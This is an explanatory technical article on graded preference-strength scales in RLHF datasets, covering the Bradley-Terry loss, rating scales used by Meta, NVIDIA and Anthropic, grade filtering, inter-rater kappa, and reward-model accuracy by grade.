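# Graded preference strength scales and margin-based losses for reward models

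## What a strength grade adds to a preference

In a graded comparison, a person compares two AI responses to the same prompt and states which is better and by how much. The person gives the second part of the answer as a strength grade, chosen from a short list of categories. Raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of human judgments, chose from "slightly better", "better" and "much better". Companies and researchers collect these judgments to train language models toward responses that people prefer. The standard training method uses only which response the person preferred. Several groups have tried to use the grade too, but whether this improves the trained model is still an open question.

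### From a rater's choice to a trained model

A freshly pretrained language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the basic recipe into three steps. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, which scores individual responses. Finally, they train the language model by reinforcement learning, with those scores as the reward.

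OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard example. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking contained between six and 36 pairs. The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter language model with a new last layer that outputs one number. In the final step, the language model wrote responses to prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm shifted the language model toward higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. No person judged responses in that step, so training could no longer draw on anything the raters knew that the reward model had failed to learn.

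Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, but it makes the same assumption about how preferences arise.

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to put a number on either, and their answers are often more reliable, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes. This is a reason to ask for comparisons instead of absolute ratings, which score one response on its own, such as 4 out of 5 for helpfulness. But a bare choice contains very little information. A strength grade is meant to recover some of the missing information while keeping the comparison.

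### The Bradley-Terry model and the plain loss

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. Nearly all of them use one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Its usual purpose, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) describes it, is to rank a set of items from contests between two at a time, each with a winner and a loser. Every item i has a positive worth pᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is its share of their combined worth:

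P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Reward models output scores that can be negative, so it is convenient to write each worth as an exponential, pᵢ = e^(rᵢ), where rᵢ is the score. Dividing top and bottom by e^(rᵢ) gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 10 to every score would leave each predicted choice exactly as it was, which is why a reward model's raw score means nothing in isolation.

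The reward gap, written Δ, is the reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater chooses the preferred response is σ(Δ), so Δ is the log odds of that choice. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes its reward model in those terms.

The training loss follows from maximum likelihood, the principle of picking the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. Suppose the dataset holds n pairs, with gaps Δ₁ to Δₙ, and treat the judgments as independent. The probability of all the recorded choices together is the product σ(Δ₁) · σ(Δ₂) · … · σ(Δₙ). The logarithm turns the product into a sum and leaves the best parameters where they were; a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum. Each pair then contributes

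plain loss = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^−Δ)

This loss is logistic regression on differences in reward. Stiennon and colleagues used it on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and released 64,832 of those comparisons. InstructGPT's reward model used it too, averaged over the pairs from each ranking.

The last column of the table gives the slope of the loss, −(1 − σ(Δ)), the rate at which the loss changes as the gap Δ grows. The size of this slope determines how hard a training step pushes the two scores apart.

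| Reward gap Δ | Probability of the rater's choice, σ(Δ) | Plain loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | −0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | −0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

At Δ = −1, the reward model ranks the two responses in the opposite order to the rater, and the pair has a strong effect on the training update. At Δ = 3, the model already gives the rater's choice a probability of 95%, so the pair has almost no further influence.

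### What the plain loss discards

Suppose a half-trained reward model assigns the same gap, Δ = 0.4, to two pairs. A rater called the winner "slightly better" in one pair and "significantly better" in the other. The plain loss doesn't use the grade, so both pairs have a loss of 0.51 and a slope of −0.40, and training pushes the scores apart equally strongly in each.

The loss keeps falling as Δ rises, even past a gap that would suit a slight preference. If the "slightly better" pair were the only one in the dataset, training would drive its two scores apart without limit. Other pairs restrain the gap because the same parameters have to fit them too. Stopping early also limits the gap, and Lambert notes that developers usually make just one pass over the data when they train a reward model.

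Many datasets contain grades that nobody uses in training. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to reduce graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, and attempts to use the magnitude have not produced a standard method. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attribute this loss of information to the Bradley-Terry model, which was designed for contests with two outcomes and has no systematic way to handle more.

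Leaving out the strength grade may not lose anything of value. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, since its job is to pick out the good ones. This is correct when a developer generates sixteen responses and keeps the top scorer, because any change to the scores that preserves their order picks the same winner.

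Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so it depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Suppose one way of answering always scores 0, and another scores 1 nine times in ten and −d the tenth time. The second averages 0.9 − 0.1d, which beats the first only if d is below 9. The order of the three outcomes is the same for every positive d, so a reward model could rank them perfectly and still train the language model to answer in the worse way. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) opens with a similar choice between a risky action and a safe one.

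Strength grades can also help when only the order of responses matters. If a rater strongly prefers A to C and only weakly prefers A to B, then B is probably better than C, though nobody compared them. Without grades, the same two choices don't show whether B or C is better. A reward model could therefore learn more from the same number of comparisons if they were graded, and ordinary accuracy tests can measure whether it does.

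### Strength from repeated votes

Binary choices can reveal strength, provided there are enough of them. Suppose n people judge the same pair and k of them prefer the first response. Write Δ for the first response's score minus the second's. The plain loss over all n votes is

−k · log σ(Δ) − (n − k) · log σ(−Δ)

When k of n annotators prefer one response, the slope of their summed loss with respect to the score gap Δ is n · σ(Δ) − k. The slope is zero when σ(Δ) = k/n. Dissenting votes keep the gap from growing further, so it settles at ln(k / (n − k)). Larger majorities therefore produce larger gaps, even if no annotator grades a response as "slightly" or "significantly" better. A 55% majority implies a gap of about 0.2, a 75% majority implies ln 3 (about 1.1), and a 95% majority implies ln 19 (about 2.9).

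A single vote gives a share of 100% and an infinite implied gap for every pair. Four votes are not much better, because the only finite gaps they can produce are 0 and ±1.1, and the result depends heavily on chance. If three quarters of all potential raters favour a response, four raters drawn at random will be unanimous for it 32% of the time and evenly split 21% of the time. The vote share is right on average, but its variance is p(1 − p)/m for m votes and a true share p (*Judging with Confidence*, 2025). At a true share of 75%, the typical error is about 22 percentage points with four votes and 7 with forty.

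*PieAPP* (2018), a project on measuring visible errors in images, used 40 responses per pair to estimate the proportion of people who prefer one image to the other. Collecting that many for all 77,280 training pairs would have required about three million judgments. This was too expensive, so the project collected votes on a subset of the pairs and estimated the rest statistically.

Preference data for language models are much sparser than that. Sun and colleagues contrast them with a public chatbot arena, where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The arena collected more than 1.7 million votes on 130 models, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. In reward modeling, the items compared are individual responses, and each is typically compared only once, so N responses yield about N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random pairings requires at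 least on the order of N log N comparisons.

Some datasets have several votes per pair. MultiPref has four and HelpSteer2 has three to five, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024). Such datasets are unusual. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) required at least two independent judgments of every response, which excluded many open datasets, so it took some of its votes from reward models instead of people.

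Average agreement between raters does not measure how divided they are on each pair. The InstructGPT contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 73% of the time. That figure would arise if every pair split the population 84 to 16, or if everyone agreed on 45% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 55%. With one vote on each pair, nobody can tell from the average which case holds, let alone which pairs raters decided at random.

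A reward model can partly recover the strength of a preference even when each pair has only one vote, which explains why reward models work as well as they do. It computes scores from features that many responses share, rather than estimating a separate score for each response, so similar pairs can act as repeats of one another. Imagine that, with one vote per pair, answers in the user's own language beat answers in another language in 95 of 100 different pairs, while answers with bullet points beat plain ones in 55 of 100. A reward model that picks up both features will learn a score gap near 2.9 for the first and near 0.2 for the second. Sun and colleagues prove a related general result: under assumptions about the smoothness of the true rewards, a neural network's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate.

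Binary votes show how strong a preference is only when they are repeated, either on the same pair or on pairs the model has learned to treat as alike. Kaufmann and colleagues make the same point about standard RLHF, which has no strength signal and so depends entirely on generalizing between comparisons. A grade may add little when similar pairs are plentiful. It is most useful for unusual prompts and small datasets, where there are no similar pairs to average over.

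### Is a grade the same thing as a majority?

Whether a grade of "significantly better" can substitute for forty votes depends on why raters disagree. In Sun and colleagues' derivation, each response has a true value, each rater adds a personal bias, and the difference between a rater's two biases follows the same logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair. Under that assumption, a larger difference in value always means a larger majority.

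A grade is evidence about how much one person thinks the difference between two answers matters, which overlaps with the odds that the next person will agree but is not the same quantity. If two answers are identical except for one misspelled word, almost everyone will choose the clean answer and call it slightly better. Two essays on a contested political question might divide raters 60 to 40, with both camps reporting a strong preference. The votes would imply a reward gap of 0.4, while the grades would suggest a much larger gap in both directions at once. *Diverging Preferences* selected pairs of roughly this second kind from MultiPref, namely those where raters chose different winners and at least one of them reported more than a slight preference.

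Grades can help only if raters report strength consistently. Grading takes extra effort and requires raters to judge their own judgment, which Kaufmann and colleagues list among the reasons to look for other signals. If one rater's "slightly" is another's "significantly", the grade may reflect the rater more than the responses.

The other question is whether a loss can use what raters report. Raters give grades in words, which developers have to turn into numbers. They can use a margin that the reward gap must exceed, a weight on the loss, a target probability below 100%, or thresholds learned from the data. Afsharrad and colleagues object that the first three rest on values that developers choose by intuition. Developers can't tell from the phrase "significantly better" whether it should count for two or three times as much as "slightly better".

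## The scales in use and how their answers are processed

Graded comparisons are older than language models. In 1952, Henry Scheffé published *An Analysis of Variance for Paired Comparisons*, a method for experiments in which judges compare two items and mark their preference on a seven- or nine-point scale. The method accounts for the effect of presentation order on judges' preferences. Telephone engineers use a similar scale for speech quality. In the comparison category rating test of the International Telecommunication Union's Recommendation P.800 (1996), listeners hear two versions of a speech sample and rate the second against the first, from "much worse" (−3) through "about the same" (0) to "much better" (+3).

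Language model developers use almost the same words. The main difference is that several leave out the zero when they collect training data.

### The wording of training scales

For *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's raters wrote a prompt, read two responses from different versions of the model, and had to choose one. They then rated their choice "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/ unsure". Meta chose comparisons over other formats mainly to get the most varied prompts, and collected 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches.

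The lowest of these grades combines two different answers, "negligibly better" and "unsure". A rater who chooses it may have judged the responses to be nearly equal, or may be unable to tell a correct proof from a wrong one. Meta's next scale, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), replaced this grade with "marginally better" and dropped "unsure". Meta also encouraged raters to improve the response they had chosen by editing it or prompting the model to revise it. For some prompts, this produced a third response that ranked above the other two.

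NVIDIA's scale for *HelpSteer2-Preference* has six graded options, scored from −3 ("Response 1 is much better than Response 2") to +3 (the reverse), with no zero. A seventh option, "Neither response is valid", is for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. This option distinguishes two useless answers from two good ones of equal quality, which neither of Meta's training scales does. Before comparing the responses, raters scored each one separately on five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. They also wrote a justification for their preference.

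NVIDIA used the same options again in 2025 for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues), a release of 40,476 comparisons, more than four times as many as before. The comparisons cover general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part, and those working on specialist subjects needed a relevant degree, work experience or fluency in the language.

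Anthropic collected grades before any of these projects but used them least. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful of two responses at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one. They could also indicate how strong each preference was. Anthropic dropped every comparison graded at the weakest strength and treated the rest as binary choices of equal weight.

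Language models now give graded judgments too. *CARE* (2026), which combines the verdicts of several AI judges, uses a prompt with six grades, three in each direction, from "far superior" down to "slightly better". The judge must answer 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 or 6. It may not answer 3, which would be a tie, and must choose 2 or 4 when the responses are very close. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) has an AI judge choose from five options, including a tie.

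| Scale | Who answers | Grades in each direction, strongest first | Tie allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touvron and colleagues, training data | People | significantly better, better, slightly better, negligibly better/unsure | No |
| Touvron and colleagues, evaluation | People | much better, better, slightly better | Yes, "About the same" |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, training data | People | significantly better, better, slightly better, marginally better | No |
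| *HelpSteer2-Preference* and Wang and colleagues | People | much better, better, slightly better | No, but "Neither response is valid" |
| *CARE* | AI judge | far superior, clearly better, slightly better | No |
| *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* | AI judge | significantly better, slightly better | Yes, "Tie, relatively the same" |

### Rules for choosing a grade

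Without further instructions, each rater has to decide how large a difference counts as "much" better. NVIDIA's guidelines for *HelpSteer2-Preference* tie the grades to particular kinds of flaw. Raters should choose "slightly better" only if the two responses are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well, and the preference rests on a minor point of clarity or formatting, or on personal taste. "Better" applies when one response is clearly better but the other is still appropriate. "Much better" applies when only one response is correct, or only one follows all the instructions.

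Under these rules, a score of 3 often means the losing response contained an error, while a score of 1 may reflect only a formatting problem. But if two correct answers differ only in readability, any of the three scores could apply, depending on whether the rater finds the difference minor, clear or major.

With a slider, developers don't have to translate words into numbers. Kaufmann and colleagues describe "scale feedback", a method by Wilde and others in which people place a slider between −1 and 1, and its distance from the centre is meant to be proportional to the difference in reward. The developer must still assume that 0.6 means the same to every rater. Another method they describe, DistQ, needs neither words nor numbers. A person sees two comparisons, chooses the one that is easier to decide, and then gives a preference for that one. This gives the relative strength of two preferences,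 but it requires people to think about how hard each comparison is.

The language model datasets above all use verbal grades. None of their developers reports trying a slider, so the choice may rest on convenience. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) is a user study of six interfaces, including sliders, radio buttons and rankings. It found that people decided faster when the interface offered comparisons.

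### Forced choice or a midpoint

NVIDIA left out the tie option so that raters would have to choose a response and look harder at small differences, citing Anthropic and Meta as precedents. Its own data give some support for this decision. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs whose two responses had received the same helpfulness score. With a midpoint available, they might have marked many of those pairs as ties.

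But a rater who sees no difference still has to pick an answer, and the choice may depend on things unrelated to quality. NVIDIA told raters to prefer the shorter answer when they found everything else equal. This makes tie-breaking more consistent, but it also builds a preference for short answers into the "slightly better" pairs, and a reward model trained on them can learn that preference.

The order of the responses may also affect ratings. In the same dataset, the second response won 41.6% of pairs and the first won 36.5%. Most of this difference came from the weakest grade, where the second response led by 18.5% to 14.8%. NVIDIA suggests that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters favoured the response they read last. Stronger models should also have raised the share of "better" and "much better" verdicts, so the concentration in the weakest grade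 fits the second explanation better, though this evidence is not conclusive.

Removing the tie option can also lead people to avoid answering in other ways. In the 2026 user study, participants who could not mark options as equal when ranking lists left their preferences incomplete significantly more often. This result may not carry over to pairs.

NVIDIA's data still contained ties, because several raters scored each pair and NVIDIA averaged their scores. The average rounded to zero in 22% of pairs. Such a tie differs from one that a rater selects, because every rater reported a preference but they disagreed about which response was better. NVIDIA excluded these pairs from training for both datasets.

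For evaluation, Meta asked raters which of two models' responses was better, on a seven-point scale with "About the same" in the middle. Touvron and colleagues do not explain why this scale has a midpoint when the other does not, but a plausible reason is that the plain loss cannot use a tie, because it needs a preferred and a rejected response, while a comparison of two models can. A tie is useful evidence that the models perform equally well, and forcing a choice would replace it with a nearly random answer.

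The public voting site *Chatbot Arena* (2024) uses no grades. Visitors pick a winner or, if they cannot, choose "tie" or "both are bad".

### Filtering by grade

Developers often use grades to decide which pairs to train on. Anthropic's rule removed only pairs with the weakest preference strength. For Llama 3, Meta discarded pairs with the two lower grades and kept those in which the chosen response was "significantly better" or "better", according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. It did this for both the reward model and DPO. Meta had by then removed the margin from its reward model loss, so the grade affected training only by determining whether a pair was included.

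The argument for filtering out close pairs is that their labels are unreliable. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, Touvron and colleagues' reward model matched the rater's choice in 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs but only 54.7% of "negligibly better/ unsure" pairs, where guessing would score 50%. They attribute this to raters' subjectivity and to the fine details that decide such choices. They also argue that accuracy on the clearer pairs matters most for improving the chat model.

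These figures show that close pairs are hard to predict, but not that they harm training. Conflicting choices on close pairs keep the reward gap small, as it should be for two nearly equal responses. Filtering out these pairs removes that limit on the gap.

Filtering also changes what the reward gap measures. Suppose 100 people compare responses A and B on a scale with two grades. Thirty call A significantly better and 30 slightly better, while 10 call B significantly better and 30 slightly better. A has 60% of the votes, which implies a gap of 0.4. If the developer drops every "slightly better" answer, A has 30 of the remaining 40 votes, or 75%, and the implied gap rises to 1.1. The reward model then estimates the odds among people with a clear preference, which can be much more lopsided than the odds among everyone. Filtering therefore widens some gaps even though the loss contains no margin.

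Another difficulty is that the share of close pairs changes as a project goes on. In the Llama 2 data, the proportion of pairs in the lowest grade rose sharply over the 14 batches, because better models produced pairs of equally good responses. A filter that discards close pairs therefore removes more of each new batch, mostly comparisons between good answers. Meta made the prompts harder after each round of Llama 3 training, to target areas where the model was still weak. This may also have kept the differences between responses large enough to pass the filter, though Meta does not give this as a reason.

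A fixed cutoff can also change the mix of subjects in the data. Wang and colleagues found that verdicts on general, science and code prompts clustered around "better" in both directions, while those on multilingual prompts clustered around zero. Translated supplied the multilingual raters and Scale AI supplied the others, and Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts were easier, which would make the responses more alike. If NVIDIA had applied Meta's cutoff, it would have discarded a larger share of the multilingual data than of the rest, possibly only because of how one company trained its raters.

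### Reporting win rates

Evaluators usually reduce graded answers to a win rate, and how they do so can change which model ranks higher. Touvron and colleagues had three raters judge each pair of responses on a seven-point scale, using more than 4,000 prompts, but reported only wins, ties and losses, so "slightly better" counted as much as "much better". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also used a seven-point scale in its human evaluations, but counted only "better" and "much better" as wins.

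Grades can also act as weights. For a benchmark in *Chatbot Arena*, the language model GPT-4-Turbo compared each model's answers to 350 prompts with those of an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. It judged each pair in both orders to cancel any bias toward the answer shown first or second. A win scored 10, a tie 5 and a loss 0, and a significant win or loss counted three times in the average.

To see how much the rule matters, suppose 100 judgments of models A and B are split as follows: 5 "A much better", 10 "A better", 30 "A slightly better", 15 "about the same", 10 "B slightly better", 15 "B better" and 15 "B much better".

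| Rule | Wins for A | Wins for B |
|---|---|---|
| Every grade counts once | 45 | 40 |
| Only "better" and "much better" count | 15 | 30 |
| Every grade counts, "much better" three times | 55 | 70 |

A leads under the first rule and B under the other two, because raters prefer A more often but usually only slightly, while B's wins tend to be larger. The choice between these rules depends on how reliable a "slightly better" rating is. If it is close to a coin flip, discarding it removes noise. If it reflects a small but real difference that users will meet every day, A may be the better model to release.

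## Whether raters use the strength categories consistently

A loss that uses strength grades treats one rater's "much better" as equivalent to another's. Testing whether raters use the grades the same way requires several people to grade the same pairs. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five people graded each pair. Their agreement was moderate before NVIDIA filtered the answers and very high afterwards, but agreement in the filtered data is weak evidence of how consistently the raters used the scale.

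### Measuring agreement on a graded scale

The percentage of identical answers is a poor measure of agreement on a graded scale. It counts matches that would have happened by chance, and it treats "better" against "much better" as just as serious a disagreement as two opposite winners. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. *WordNet-feelings* (2018), a study of words for emotions, gives the basic formula:

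κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

where P(A) is the share of answers that match and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

NVIDIA used the quadratic-weighted version, which also takes account of how far apart two answers are:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of pairs to which the first rater gave grade i and the second gave grade j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. In words, weighted kappa is 1 minus the average squared disagreement divided by the average that chance would produce. Suppose two raters grade four pairs from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better):

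| Pair | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| D | −3 | −2 | 1 |

The average squared difference is 1.5. The chance figure comes from matching every grade from Rater 1 with every grade from Rater 2. These 16 combinations have an average squared difference of 7.5, so κ = 1 − 1.5/7.5 = 0.80. The unweighted kappa for the same answers is only 0.14, because the raters gave identical grades to just one pair.

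Weighted kappa combines agreement about the winner with agreement about strength. The raters chose different winners for pair C, but weighted kappa penalizes this no more than ratings of 3 and 1, which favor the same response. If two raters always choose the same winner, but one always says "much better" and the other always says "slightly better", their weighted kappa is only 0.60 when each response wins half the time.

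Researchers often describe kappa values with Landis and Koch's terms, which *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) reproduces: 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. These terms can mislead because kappa also depends on how often raters use each category. In that study, annotators gave the same label to 95% of the reviews on average, but kappa was only moderate because the labels were so unevenly distributed.

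### Agreement before and after filtering

The raw grades in *HelpSteer2-Preference* had a weighted kappa of 0.489. NVIDIA then kept the three most similar grades for each pair and dropped the roughly 10% of pairs in which those three were more than two points apart. This raised kappa to 0.843. Removing the 22% of samples whose average grade rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

NVIDIA concluded that removing outliers is an effective way to improve agreement. This is true of the data, but deleting the answers that differ most will raise agreement in any dataset. The raters had already answered, so the deletions did not change how consistently they used the scale.

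Random grades can produce nearly the same filtered kappa values as NVIDIA's raters. Suppose three people grade every pair by rolling a die, with one face for each of the six options, so that they agree only by chance. Of the 216 possible combinations of three grades, 60 pass NVIDIA's filter, which allows a spread of at most two points. In 54 of these, all three people favour the same response, and the other six are mixtures of −1 and 1. Within the 60, the average squared difference between two people is 1.47, against 8.6 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 0.83. Removing the six mixtures, whose averages all round to zero, raises it to 0.86.

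NVIDIA's raters clearly agreed more than they would have by grading at random. Both the raw figure of 0.489 and the small share of pairs removed by the filter show this, since the filter would have removed 72% of randomly graded pairs. But the comparison with random grading under the filter works only for pairs with few raters. With five raters, the filter can never remove a pair, because at least three of them must favour the same response, and three grades on the same side of the scale are never more than two points apart.

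The filter also ensures that the three kept grades for every training pair favor the same response. Three grades within two points of each other can favor different responses only if each is −1 or 1. Their average then rounds to zero, which excludes the pair from training. Raters who agreed on every winner but chose among the three strengths at random would have a weighted kappa of 0.86. The exact value depends on how common each grade is, but 0.878 is weak evidence that raters who agreed on the winner also agreed on the strength.

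### How averaging changes a grade

NVIDIA averages the three kept grades and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. Very different sets of opinions can end up with the same grade:

| Raters' grades | Grades kept | Average | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | all | 2 | 2, "better" |
| 3, 1, 1 | all | 1.67 | 2, "better" |
| −1, −1, 1 | all | −0.33 | 0, removed before training |
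| −3, 3, 3 | all | 1 | none, because the grades are too far apart |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 1.33 | none, because the grades are too far apart |
| −3, −3, 2, 3, 3 | 2, 3, 3 | 2.67 | 3, "much better" |

In the second row, the recorded grade is "better" although no rater chose it. Two raters saw a slight difference and one saw a large one.

Averaging also turns disagreement about the winner into a weak preference. In the third row, three people each had a slight preference, and the result looks like a tie. The fourth row is more serious because everyone saw a large difference but they disagreed about which response was better. NVIDIA's limit removes this pair. A developer who averaged the grades without such a limit would record a 1 and train on the pair as "slightly better", although nobody thought the difference was slight.

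The last row has the opposite problem. Two of the five raters strongly preferred the first response, but the dataset records a strong preference for the second because their grades are not among the three most similar. When four raters are similarly divided, as in the fifth row (NVIDIA's own example), the pair is removed. The number of raters can therefore determine whether a disputed pair is removed or stays in the dataset with no record of the disagreement.

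### Agreement in other datasets

*Diverging Preferences* reports agreement on two datasets without removing the most disputed pairs. In MultiPref, four people from a pool of 189 graded each of about 10,000 pairs, calling one response "significantly" or "slightly" better or declaring a tie. Weighted kappa was 0.268. In HelpSteer2, raters scored each response separately, so the researchers used the difference between the two scores as the preference and found a kappa of 0.389. Both values are in the "fair" band. They do not establish that the raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* were more consistent, because the scales, raters and prompts all differed.

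In 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, raters chose different winners and at least one rater's preference was more than slight. Raters expressed significant preferences in both directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. A single rater's "significantly better" label would not show whether another rater preferred the other response just as strongly.

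The researchers also read samples of these disputed pairs to find out why raters disagreed. A disagreement could have several causes. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and ambiguous prompts were a factor in about a fifth of each. Errors in the responses were a factor in only 14% and 24%, respectively. Better instructions might help raters notice errors, but they cannot make raters agree on length unless they specify which length to prefer.

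*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found similarly low agreement when it collected new judgments on an existing preference dataset. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and works with any number of raters, was 0.25. The new raters matched the original choice 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic had reported 63% agreement with its own crowdworkers in 2022.

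For NVIDIA's later dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 overall and above 0.8 for each type of prompt. These values are much closer to the filtered figures for *HelpSteer2-Preference* than to the raw one, so they probably describe filtered answers too. The grades are also more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.95 compared with 1.72, and a wider spread raises kappa by increasing the disagreement expected by chance.

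The share of ties also suggests a real improvement. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) lists the number of training records in both datasets before and after removing ties. Ties made up 22% of the HelpSteer2 records but less than 6% of the HelpSteer3 records. If NVIDIA processed both sets in the same way, the newer raters split over slight preferences much less often. They may have been more consistent, or their pairs may have been easier to judge.

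### Size, confidence and expected agreement

Some disagreement about grades may arise because raters are answering different questions. "Much better" can describe the size of the difference between two responses. It can also express how confident the rater is of having chosen the right one, or how many other people the rater would expect to make the same choice. These often go together, but not always:

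| Pair | Size of the difference | Rater's confidence | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical answers, one with a broken link | Small | High | High |
| Two drug doses, one of them dangerous, judged by someone without medical training | Large | Low | High among doctors, low among others |
| A short and a long answer, both correct | Large for someone with a strong taste | High | Low |

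The scales in use don't separate the size of a preference from the rater's confidence in it or the agreement expected from other raters. Meta's "negligibly better/ unsure" combines size with confidence, and NVIDIA's "slightly better", which also covers matters of personal taste, combines size with expected agreement. A rater with a strong personal preference for short answers has to choose between reporting its strength and indicating that it is only personal.

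Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, define strength purely as agreement. They take n yes-or-no judgments of the same pair, of which k favour one response, and calculate

m = |k − n/2| / (n/2)

A nine-to-one majority among ten judgments gives 0.8, and an even split gives 0. A language model produced the judgments, because paying several people to judge every pair in existing datasets would cost too much.

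Users probably disagree mainly about two kinds of response pair. In the first, the responses are paraphrases of each other. The difference between them is small and agreement is low, so a strength grade based on either measure would be weak. In the second, the prompt has several acceptable answers, such as a request for a holiday destination, and users may split evenly even if they have strong preferences.

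Reward models trained on binary choices do not reliably make up for this. In theory, training on several votes per pair should keep the reward gap small when raters disagree. *Diverging Preferences* tested this by training 8-billion-parameter reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including a version that treated every vote as a separate example. The gaps were about as large for disputed pairs as for pairs raters agreed on. Strength grades could supply the missing information about disagreement if they reflect how many raters would be expected to agree, but they might make the problem worse if they reflect how much better one response is.

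### Accuracy by grade

Despite all this, strength grades do carry information. The best evidence comes from Llama 2, for which Touvron and colleagues trained one reward model to judge helpfulness and another to judge safety. They set aside 1,000 comparisons from each weekly batch for testing and counted how often each model chose the same response as the human rater:

| Reward model | Test data | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/ unsure |
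|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |
| Safety | Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% |

Accuracy falls with every step down the scale in all four rows. If raters had chosen grades at random, the four columns would be roughly equal. Meta used the grades to train these models, which might have made them more accurate on the clearer pairs, but accuracy also fell, from 79.1% to 54.5%, for a helpfulness model trained without the grades.

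Low accuracy on weak grades could mean that people disagree about those pairs, which makes the recorded choice close to a coin flip, or that the difference is real but too subtle for the model to detect. Touvron and colleagues mention that raters agreed more often on distinct pairs than on similar ones, which supports the first explanation, but they do not give the figures.

The steps between the grades are unequal. In the first row, the odds that the model matches the rater are about 1.2 to 1 for the lowest grade, 1.6 to 1 for "slightly better", 2.1 to 1 for "better" and 4.2 to 1 for "significantly better". The last step doubles the odds, while each of the others raises them by about a third. These figures don't support coding the grades as evenly spaced numbers.

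### Predicting another rater's choice

Khorasani and colleagues tested more directly whether one person's grade predicts another person's choice. For each pair in HelpSteer3, they hid one rater's answer, kept the cases in which all the other raters favoured the same response, and checked whether the hidden answer favoured it too. When the others' average strength was between 1 and 1.5, the hidden rater agreed in 96.35% of 3,236 cases. Above 1.5, the hidden rater agreed in all 3,929 cases.

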